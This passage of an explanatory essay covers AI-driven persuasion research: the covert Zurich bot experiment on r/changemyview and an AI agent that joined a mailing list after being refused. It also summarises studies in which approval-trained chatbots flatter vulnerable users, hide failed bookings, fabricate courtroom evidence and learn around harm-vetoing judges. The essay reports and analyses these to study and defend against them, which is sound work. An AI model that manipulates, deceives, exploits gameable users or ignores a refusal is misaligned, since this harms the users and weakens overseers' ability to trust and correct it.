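Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the "low risk" label and pointed to the distress in the Reddit discussion as evidence of harm. Hurst considers a study low-risk only if its risks are like those people face in daily life, and thinks the fake trauma therapist would probably have disqualified this one.

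Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people and, if not, whether the forum could serve its purpose. A defender could argue that members already faced the risk of being deceived, because strangers on Reddit invent credentials and tragedies all the time. That seems fair for a single comment but less convincing for the forum as a whole, because one person's lie about being a veteran doesn't usually raise those doubts.

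Much of the distress came from finding out about the experiment. The researchers had always planned to disclose it, so the reaction to the disclosure was a foreseeable effect of the study, and the committee should have counted it among the risks.

The researchers relied most heavily on the third premise, that the knowledge was important. *CMV subreddit infiltrated by bots for an unethical university experiment* (Bhaskar, 2025) reports that they told the news site Engadget that the study's potential benefits "substantially outweigh its risks". Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, agrees that high social value can sometimes justify deception. But Kerasidou distinguishes a study's social value from its scientific value, and thinks researchers should engage with the community while planning a study.

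Tests on archived posts can't show whether a live poster will change their mind, so the moderators went too far when they replied that the experiment demonstrated "nothing new". A better objection is that the design couldn't produce the knowledge that was supposed to justify it. Because the models could invent personas, the results don't separate the effect of good arguments from that of false stories, which is one of the first things a platform would need to know to protect its users. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs the research ethics commission of the canton of Vaud, stated the principle: "Bad science is bad ethics." Even a rough estimate from a real forum may have been worth having, but the team deceived people to get one that outsiders can't properly check.

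The last premise is that malicious operators already run networks of covert accounts, or soon will, so a few more would do little additional harm and the results would help platforms defend themselves. The usual objection is that other people's deception doesn't give researchers permission to add to it. Security testers who imitate burglars get the building owner's permission first. The Zurich team was in effect testing Reddit's detection systems and could have approached the company, but Lee says Reddit knew nothing of the experiment until it was over.

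Reddit might have refused in order to avoid embarrassment. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) criticizes companies for restricting outside research while experimenting on their own users, and says industry is probably running many more unethical AI experiments with even less oversight. The Coalition still condemned the Zurich experiment. Companies use this kind of scandal as an excuse to shut researchers out, so a covert study can make it harder for anyone to study the bad actors. The Coalition wants both companies and researchers to be open about the experiments they run on the public.

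### The profiles and the missing debriefing

The defence barely addresses some of the tests for waiving consent, including the one on identifiable information. The generic condition didn't need any such information, so the team could have measured the models' persuasiveness without profiling anybody. The researchers said they used only broad attributes and a two-step process to protect privacy. The Decoder points out that this doesn't fully match the registered plan, in which the model was instructed to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive.

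Debriefing is another. Hurst says that researchers must explain the study to participants as soon as possible and let them opt out of having their data used. The committee's 2025 guidance is stricter. After covert data collection, researchers must explain the deception immediately and obtain written consent before they use the data. (It isn't clear whether this rule was already in force when the committee reviewed the experiment.)

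The Zurich team told the moderators about the experiment. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling the members the following month. The moderators' post and the press coverage don't mention any message from the researchers to individual posters or any offer to delete their data. Krishna and colleagues had shown on Instagram that such messages were feasible. The apparent lack of a debriefing may be the least excusable of the failures, because a debriefing after the last comment could not have spoiled the results.

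Some version of the study might still have qualified for a waiver of consent. With hindsight, Hurst would have required the moderators' authorisation and a debriefing with a chance to opt out, but admits that a committee might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. A version that met those two requirements and barred the AI from inventing personal experiences would have been much easier to defend.

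### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Alpert and Adams compare the case to Facebook's study of emotional contagion, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2014. For a week in 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer of their friends' posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words, then measured the emotional words in the users' own posts. The effects were statistically detectable but tiny.

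After a public outcry, the journal added an expression of concern, which warns readers about a paper without retracting it. Its editor accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but wrote that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Two of the researchers had worked on the paper at Cornell University, whose ethics board had decided it didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

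Facebook's study involved several hundred times as many people as the Zurich archive had threads. The Zurich team's deception was more serious, though, because its accounts posted false life stories and broke the platform's rules, while Facebook hid genuine posts by people's friends.

In both cases, it was unclear which institution was responsible for the participants. Cornell's board did not review the study because a company had collected the data, and the University of Zurich said it was not responsible because the lead researcher had left. An ethics board that reviews only research by its own institution's employees will miss experiments like these, however strict its standards are.

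### Disclosure without permission

The Zurich accounts did not disclose what they were and did not have the forum's permission. In October 2026, an AI agent called Velvet Vale disclosed that it was an AI, but the community still objected.

The agent joined AIR-L, the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers, which has about 7,500 subscribers. Kettemann recounts in *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür* that the association had told the agent in early September that it was not welcome. The agent subscribed anyway through the automated sign-up form and read the list for weeks without posting. On 15 October it posted an introduction that described it as an "AI identity" and raised the question of whether an openly identified AI could take part in an intellectual community. The introduction mentioned that the agent had told the list's operators it was an AI, but left out that they had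 turned it down.

The association removed the agent within hours, citing accountability and consent. More than 100 replies followed within two days, most of them critical. Kettemann argues that the ethical violation was disregarding the refusal, not an AI's attempt to join. The disclosure was also incomplete, since members still didn't know who was running the agent or what would happen to the messages it had read. Kettemann suspects that a private individual set it up with an open-ended instruction to follow academic debates.

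The list's archive is public, however, so bots can already crawl it and developers can train models on it. Nobody had asked the members about that, and none had complained. Kettemann suggests that an anonymous crawler is easier to tolerate because people don't notice it, whereas Velvet Vale behaved like a colleague.

The r/changemyview moderators make a somewhat better distinction. One told Retraction Watch that they are happy to give researchers data, but that "actively manipulating members" is different from observing them. On this view, an agent that only reads takes much less from a community than one that posts, though members may reasonably want a say in both.

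A rule against all agents also has drawbacks. Kettemann notes that excluding agents that identify themselves may reward those that don't. But an association can't weigh that argument if an agent's operator feels free to ignore its answer.

### Studies that ask first

Researchers have several ways to study persuasion with consent, and each gives up a different kind of realism.

The simplest alternative is to recruit debaters, as the controlled trial of GPT-4 did. Participants agree to take part in a study and can argue without knowing whether their opponent is a person or a model. Researchers can assign them at random and measure their opinions before and after the debate. But the participants didn't come to the debate because a question was bothering them, and they may concede a point more readily when they have nothing at stake.

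According to Alpert and Adams, OpenAI recruited testers and asked them to evaluate posts, using material from the same forum. This method doesn't require deceiving forum members, and testers can compare many responses to one post. However, testers judge whether an argument is persuasive, which is not the same as being persuaded by it.

Researchers can also get consent without revealing a study's exact purpose. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation, describe studies in which researchers tell participants the topic is news consumption in general and reveal the interest in fake news only at the end. This makes participants less suspicious of particular messages, but they still know they are in a study.

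An opt-in browser extension comes closer to ordinary use of a forum. Volunteers install software that can alter the pages they see. On r/changemyview, it could add an AI-written reply, visible only to the volunteer, to the real replies under the volunteer's own post. The volunteer would know that some replies might be artificial but not which ones. The opinion and the setting would be real, and only people who had agreed would see the experimental text. But other members couldn't challenge a false claim in the inserted reply, and people willing to install research software are probably not typical of the forum.

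The most realistic option would be a covert trial that the community had approved in advance. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article borrows an idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argued that people can consent to a *type* of secret without learning the secret. The moderators could ask members whether they would accept some undisclosed AI comments over the next six months, let anyone opt out, and reveal the accounts at the end. Members would become more suspicious of every comment, so the absolute success rates would fall. The comparison between models and people might still be fairly reliable, because human commenters would face much of the same suspicion. If the members voted no, the researchers would have to find another forum or start their own, where far fewer people would probably post.

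## Why rewarding approval can favour manipulation

People often approve of help, so training an agent on their approval favours helpful replies. It also favours flattering people, concealing things from them or changing what they want, wherever these get more approval than help does. Asking for their consent first wouldn't prevent this.

### What the training maximises

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model an agent whose actions can change the person reacting to it. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

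$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(y_t,\theta_t)\Big], \qquad \theta_{t+1}\sim T(\cdot \mid \theta_t, y_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the agent's response at step $t$, $\theta_t$ is the person's state, and $r$ is the reaction, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for anything else. The state includes whatever affects the reaction, such as mood, beliefs and preferences. $T$ describes how a response changes the state, and $H$, the horizon, is the number of steps over which reactions count.

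A response can raise the total by getting a better reaction now, or by putting the person in a state where they will react better later. The formula has no term for how the response does either.

Suppose Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. Showing him one at every step therefore earns $100(H-2)$ in total over $H$ steps. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories is the better policy whenever there are more than two steps, even though the original Bob would have objected to every one he was shown.

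Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about a person with two possible states, whom the agent can move permanently from one to the other. If the average long-run reaction is better after the move than anything the agent could achieve without it, every optimal policy makes the move when the horizon is long enough.

But the same formula rewards good influence. If the conspiracy theories were difficult novels, and Bob were a reluctant reader who comes to love them, the numbers could be the same. The argument is that the score doesn't distinguish teaching from indoctrination, so training on approval favours manipulation whenever manipulation scores higher. This doesn't mean that such training must produce manipulation.

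### A worked example with 2% gameable users

Manipulation can also increase reward without changing anyone's preferences. Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if harmful means can lead them to give positive feedback. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 98% of a chatbot's users are ordinary and 2% are gameable. Both groups approve of an honest reply 60% of the time. A harmful, flattering reply, such as praise for a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine, gets approval from 20% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones.

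| Policy | Approval, ordinary users | Approval, gameable users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.214 |
| Flatters only gameable users | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.606 |

The policy that scores highest harms the gameable users and treats everyone else well. Flattering everyone scores very badly, so a developer who tested only that policy might wrongly conclude that rewarding approval protects users.

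This assumes that the agent recognises gameable users perfectly. Let $a$ be the share of gameable users it flatters (the true-positive rate) and $b$ the share of ordinary users it flatters by mistake (the false-positive rate). Average approval is then

$$0.6 + 0.02(0.3)\,a - 0.98(0.4)\,b \;=\; 0.6 + 0.006\,a - 0.392\,b,$$

so targeting pays only if $a$ is more than about 65 times $b$. An agent that catches 80% of gameable users can afford to misjudge only about 1.2% of ordinary ones.

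The required ratio is as high as 65 mostly because gameable users are rare. If 20% of users were gameable instead of 2%, it would drop to about 5. For any particular user, flattery raises the expected reward once the probability that they are gameable exceeds 4/7 (about 57%). Someone who has just written three paragraphs about trusting the chatbot more than their doctor might well exceed that threshold.

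An agent can also exploit what users reveal about themselves as they talk. Williams and colleagues contrast this with training on ratings from paid annotators, about whom the model usually knows nothing, so it can exploit only the weaknesses they share on average. In their simulations, models learned to target the 2% of users whose feedback could be gamed.

If each user gave one reaction, an A/B test would need roughly 100,000 people on each version to reliably detect a gain of 0.6 percentage points. A large company has enough users to run that test, and the version that targets gameable people would win it.

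This incentive to manipulate depends on gameable users preferring the harmful reply. If only 55% of them approved of it, the model would earn the most approval by being honest with everyone. The evidence about real users is mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people prefer sycophantic answers, while *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds little evidence that users' choices push models towards more distorting sycophancy.

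### Incentives that stay hidden until developers select for them

An agent may never learn a behaviour that would raise its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish an incentive that is present from one that is "revealed", meaning that the learning algorithm would find it given enough training. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve by making better predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. If the algorithm receives no information about how its recommendations affect who comes back, the incentive to drive readers away stays hidden.

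Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Cooperation is the undesired behaviour because it represents any sacrifice an agent makes now to change its future circumstances. All the learners were set to maximise only the current round's score, and ordinary ones almost never cooperated. But when the researchers trained populations of learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best, cooperation often took hold. Each learner still maximised only its current score, but selection favoured those that benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

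The study didn't cover A/B tests of chatbots, but a similar problem could arise there. A company might train every version of its chatbot on immediate thumbs-ups, then keep the version with the best 30-day retention. This could favour a version that makes users dependent, even though later visits played no part in the training.

### Changing the judge or the evidence

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intended. An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process meant to make the two match, by altering either the function that assigns the reward or the information that function receives. When the reward comes from a person, the agent can change what the person values or control what they see. Bob's agent changes what Bob values.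 A booking agent that hides a failed reservation controls what the traveller sees, without needing to change the traveller's values.

Everitt and colleagues look for these incentives by drawing diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can gain from influencing the person's judgement only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that judgement to the reward, and even then the diagram alone can't establish that it would gain. Live signals create such a chain and archived signals don't, although the agent can still exploit weaknesses recorded in the old votes.

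One proposed remedy is to evaluate future outcomes with the current reward function, so that the agent gains nothing by changing it. Another is to estimate what the person would have wanted if the agent had followed some safe, fixed policy. Both rely on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That is plausible for a program running on a server but not for human preferences, which also affect what the person does. The first remedy also depends on when preferences are recorded. If developers recorded Bob's preferences after his conversion, the agent would have reason to keep him a conspiracy theorist.

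*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes marking parts of the world as "delicate", so that the agent doesn't use them as a means to reward. In its simplest example, an agent learns to walk the long way round instead of pushing a person off a path into the river. A developer could treat preferences as delicate too, but would first have to model them, which is much harder than recording a person's position.

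### How much preference change can pay

Recommender systems have the same problem as chatbots, since what they show people can change what people want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on simulated users, who could develop preferences that made them more predictable and therefore easier to engage. They compared recommenders trained for immediate engagement, for long-term engagement, and for long-term engagement with a penalty for shifting preferences. They then scored the chosen content again using the users' initial preferences.

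| Recommender | Engagement | Score by users' initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Optimising for the long term raised engagement by nearly a third, but users were getting content that had no value by their original standards. The penalty reversed this but substantially reduced engagement, so a company might not adopt it voluntarily. However, the simulation was deliberately set up to reward shifting users' preferences. It shows that a standard learning algorithm can learn to do this, but not how often real products would reward it. The same limit applies to *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), in which another standard algorithm learned to shift simulated users' tastes.

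### When people don't want what they choose

Engagement can mislead even a developer who wants only to make users happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model each user as an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the real ones. Suppose an item (a post, a video or a chatbot's reply) is worth $v$ on average to the thoughtful self, and the time it takes is worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability $q$. With probability $p$, the item hooks the impulsive self, and the user stays for another whether or not they want to. As long as the user visits at all, the expected session length and net benefit are

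$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

With $v=2$, $W=1$, $q=0.8$ and $p=0$, the user views five items and gains 5. If the developer makes the content more worthwhile, raising $q$ to 0.9, the user views ten items and gains 10. If the developer instead makes it more compulsive, raising $p$ to 5/6, the user also views ten items but gains nothing. If $p$ is any higher, the user foresees a loss and stops visiting, so a developer who keeps raising $p$ sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

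Return visits are better evidence in this model because people don't come back to something that makes them worse off overall. But they do come back for almost no benefit, and the model leaves out how using an addictive product can change how much a person needs it later.

### When the argument weakens

An agent can't learn from reactions to replies it never gives. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make this precise for training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Under ideal optimisation, the trained policy is

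$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. A reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Shapira and colleagues add that training has almost no effect if the original model almost never agrees with the user's false belief.

When the penalty is weak, training can make even rare flattery common. In the worked example, flattery scores 0.3 more than honesty with a gameable user, so training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.3/\beta}$. If the original model flatters such users once in a thousand replies, the rate rises to 2% with $\beta = 0.1$, 29% with $\beta = 0.05$, and 96% with $\beta = 0.03$.

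Best-of-N selection has a more limited effect, because it can make a given reply at most N times as likely. With 16 candidates, a flattering reply that appears once in a thousand times would appear at most 16 times in a thousand. But the effect compounds if the developers fine-tune the agent to reproduce the selected replies, then repeat the process with the new agent. If the reward model always ranks flattery first, the rate of flattery rises from 0.1% to 1.6%, then 23%, then 98%. A drift penalty allows the same kind of compounding if it measures distance from the latest version of the agent instead of the original.

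The reward also has to favour the bad reply, and often it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues gave publicly available reward models prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged an earlier answer. For 30–40% of the prompts, replies that endorsed the user's mistake scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. Best-of-N selection made the agent more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, since people may favour answers that match their own misconceptions. If so, live signals from users would be riskier than ratings from independent annotators.

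Shortening the horizon to a single response removes any gain from changing how the person reacts later, which would protect Bob. It would not protect the gameable users in the worked example, who approve immediately. It can even make things worse. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but loses trust later, so only an agent with a longer horizon would learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes every incentive to influence people.

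Developers can also add a competing reward. Suppose approval has weight $w$ in the score, an accuracy check has weight $1-w$, and honest replies pass the check while flattering ones fail. Flattering a gameable user then scores higher than honesty only if $0.3w > 1-w$, which requires approval to make up more than 77% of the score. If the check misses half of the flattering replies, the threshold falls to about 63%. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found predicted thumbs-ups and continued chat too easy to hack for direct reinforcement learning, so they used these signals as side scores for ranking candidate replies instead.

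The best protection is a training signal that depends on whether the reply helped. Travellers who rated a booking agent at the airport gate, for example, would not reward it for falsely confirming a booking. *RLHS* (2025) tried a version of this by showing raters simulated consequences before they gave feedback. In simulations and experiments with people, the resulting agents served users' interests better than agents trained on immediate feedback.

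Waiting before asking for a person's approval helps against concealment, because the person often learns the truth in the meantime. It doesn't help if the agent has changed what the person wants, because they would still approve when looking back. If the reward depends only on the person's final opinion, changing what they want can earn the agent reward even when it plans only one step ahead.

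## Training experiments with simulated users and audiences

An incentive to manipulate does harm only if the agent learns to act on it during training. Testing whether this happens with real people would mean repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might learn to encourage their worst habits, so researchers have mostly used other language models to simulate people. The simulations show that training can produce manipulative strategies, even ones that work on very few users, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen with real users.

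### Simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams and colleagues ran the founding experiment. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 130,000 situations in which someone might turn to a chatbot. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot answered 160 users, in conversations of one or two turns.
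2. A second language model, playing the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The ten best-rated conversations counted as thumbs-up and the ten worst-rated as thumbs-down. The other 140 dropped out.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made the thumbs-up replies more probable and the thumbs-down replies less probable.

The updated chatbot then answered the next batch, so the loop imitates training on live signals. KTO suits thumbs because it needs only replies marked good or bad, not pairs of replies to the same message. The rating was an average,

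$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k),$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability that the rating model gave to the score $k$. The researchers ranked these averages instead of asking for thumbs directly because the models were very bad at reacting only occasionally, as real users do.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a habit they were struggling with, such as gambling | To encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
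| Booking | Not hearing about errors | To report failed bookings as successful, ignore the failure, or steer users away from booking |
| Advice on actions | Replies around a risky step that, if they took it, went well | To play down the risks, so that more users took the step |
| Politics | Agreement with their ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot's replies were mostly unproblematic, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and "borrowing against your future winnings". Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

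The researchers wrote the bad incentives into the prompts. They told the rating model that an overspending user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the advice setting, everyone who took the risky step enjoyed it, which they concede is unrealistic. They told the booking agent that users couldn't see error messages and would learn of an error only if the agent mentioned it. But they also told it not to give ticket details without a successful search, so it was breaking its instructions when it invented those details. The experiment therefore tests whether training finds a rewarded strategy despite safety training, not whether people would reward that strategy.

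### Singling out gameable users

Williams and colleagues at first made every simulated user gameable. For therapy talk, they then mixed in users who rewarded sound advice, reducing the gameable share to as little as 2% of users. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users, while behaving properly with everyone else. If each batch of 160 conversations mirrored the population, only about three involved a gameable user. That can be enough for the chatbot to learn the behaviour, because a harmful reply that delights one of these users may rank among the ten best.

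The chatbot had help. It received notes on each user, like those a commercial chatbot's memory might hold, and the notes on gameable users described people who were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. In follow-up experiments, the researchers changed these clues:

- When they removed the notes but left clear differences between the users' messages, the chatbot learned to target gameable users faster than before.
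- When the messages differed only subtly, it struggled in one-turn conversations but succeeded with two turns.
- When the opening situations were identical, it had to find out about users by talking to them. It ended up harming gameable users in 75% of conversations and other users in 20%.
- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to target people who liked red.

The colour result is perhaps the most informative because it shows that a model can target vulnerable people without detecting their vulnerability. The model can rely on any trait that correlates with approval of harmful replies.

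However, half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, and the evidence that a model can pick out a 2% minority comes from the version with explicit notes. With the invented approval rates from the earlier worked example, a model that flattered 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others would gain only if more than about a quarter of all users were gameable. To exploit a much smaller group, it would need better clues about who was gameable than these short conversations provided.

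### Larger models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings for 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. It made half the users gameable and measured how much more harmfully each model came to treat them than the other users. In one setting, larger models were more resistant to this kind of training.

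In therapy talk, larger models tended to exploit gameable users less. The rank correlation between model size and exploitation, which can run from −1 to 1, was −0.84. It was positive in the other two settings, at 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The link reversed clearly only when they also described the users' vulnerability in the notes and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more cautiously to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but also to be better at detecting that someone is seeking validation. This fits the earlier finding that the chatbot learned to target users faster when nothing in the notes called them gullible.

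In therapy conversations, the protection came from safety training rather than model size. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited users roughly as much as the smallest chat models did.

The training method probably mattered too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn a harmful strategy only if it already used that strategy fairly often. The KTO loop selected the highest- and lowest-rated of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply was more likely to enter the training data. A company choosing its best-rated replies from millions of conversations would be closer to the KTO loop.

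### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied audiences rather than individual users. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

For each of 1,024 training items, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, who commented on both and chose one. (The published examples of these characters are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.)

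One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on whichever version most of the characters preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict their comments. For a source item $a$, versions $m_1$ and $m_2$, preferred version $m^*$ and comments $t_1,\dots,t_{20}$, text feedback reduces the loss

$$-\log \pi(m^*\mid a)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log \pi(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2).$$

The comments can tell the model which parts of a pitch worked, whereas a choice only shows which pitch won.

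The best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Simulated users preferred the trained Qwen model's post to the untrained model's 57.5% of the time. The gain is the 7.5 points above an even split, not an increase in likes.

The 188.6% increase is from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 test posts. Chance alone would not easily produce a rise that large, but the Llama model's rate fell by 28.9% under the same training. The table shows the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

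| What GPT-4o flagged | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| "Disinformation" in speeches | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| "Disinformation" in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

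El and Zou report that social media disinformation rose by an average of 71.1% across both models and both training methods. That figure averages the percentage changes, so it is high mainly because Qwen started from a low rate. The average rate rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, an increase of about 11%.

"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what GPT-4o checked, which was whether a text contained any number that was not in the source. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78, which is a real error. But the check might also flag a harmless phrase like "three reasons to care", and it would miss an invented quotation that contained no number.

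For sales and elections, the abstract combines figures from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation that the abstract reports with it comes from Llama with text feedback. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share from Llama with rises in disinformation and populism from Qwen.

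Still, misbehaviour rose in 18 of 20 comparisons (two models, two training methods and five kinds of misbehaviour). When El and Zou replaced the characters with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city), it rose in only 13 of 20, even though the models gained about as much approval as before or more. Misrepresentation and populist language increased in every comparison with both audiences, so those findings are more reliable.

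The most dramatic figure, a 188.6% rise in Qwen's rate of social media disinformation, was unstable and fell to 77.4% in the repeat. The rate after text feedback was 4.79% both times, but the untrained model's rate was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in the repeat, even though it had not learned from either audience.

Misrepresentation explains little of these models' advantage, at least in sales. Text feedback increased Llama's misrepresentation by about 0.3 percentage points, while its excess win rate was 5.9 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would explain only about 0.3 points of the gain, so a seller could remove the flagged pitches and keep nearly all of the benefit. Milder exaggeration may have contributed more. In one example, the trained models praised a watch case's "high-quality materials" or its silicone,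 though the original description supported neither claim.

El and Zou tested one result on real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama model and the other by the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% found in simulation. The reported p-value of 0.00016 treats all 925 choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people and 49 products, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The result still suggests that a model trained with a simulated audience can learn to write pitches that real people prefer. Participants did not judge speeches or social media posts, and the test did not measure whether the pitches they preferred were the misleading ones.

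### Rewarding a change of belief

A later experiment makes fabrication easier to identify. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built a persuasion game from 1,221 historical trials at London's Old Bailey. The trained model plays the prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence. Another model plays a juror and gives its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The reward is the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. This reward is closer to a delta on r/changemyview than to a thumbs-up, because it depends on changing someone's mind.

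Training made the prosecutors, Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, much more persuasive. Against a juror who began at 10%, the average shift rose from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Fabrication also increased, from about one invented claim per trial to more than six, and was more common against this juror than against one who started at 50%. The trained models also invented more claims when trying to persuade someone to view a house or improve their diet, tasks they had not been trained on.

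Wei and colleagues found that inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and pressing the juror to update were among the strategies associated with the largest changes in belief. Logical argument was too, so fabrication was apparently just easy to learn.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only slightly.

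The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and they also tried turning vetoed conversations into thumbs-down. The vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, even though the researchers had told GPT-4o-mini that hiding errors from users counted as deception.

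The vetoes failed in booking and advice because GPT-4o-mini often missed the subtle steering, though a stronger judge might catch more of it. In therapy talk and politics, the veto removed the worst conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be consistently harmful from the borderline ones that remained. A stronger judge may not fix this unless it is also much stricter.

In the courtroom game, Wei and colleagues found that instructions about acceptable persuasion reduced bad strategies by 6% to 14% before training. Fine-tuning on honest examples helped more. Both effects faded as the model trained on the juror's beliefs. The model sometimes listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning just before using them.

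Changing the reward worked better. Leaving out the formatting bonus, the new reward was

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 - 0.3\sum_{k=1}^{11} x_k,$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's probability of convicting before and after the three rounds, and $x_k$ is 1 if the prosecutor used bad strategy $k$ and 0 otherwise. Using one bad strategy cost as much as moving the juror by 30 percentage points would earn. This cut bad strategies by more than half, and by 60% to 72% when the model had first trained on honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini. Threats and pressure fell more than fabrication and distortion did.

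The penalty made the models less persuasive than they would otherwise have become. Without the honest examples, they improved by only about a quarter. A company that competes on persuasion would have a reason to leave the penalty out. The measurement also has a weakness, because the same model played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the bad strategies afterwards. Some of the improvement may reflect the prosecutor learning what that model overlooks.

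Teaching the prosecutor to recognise fabricated claims made it almost perfect at spotting them, but it still used about as many bad strategies as before.

### Tests that missed the change

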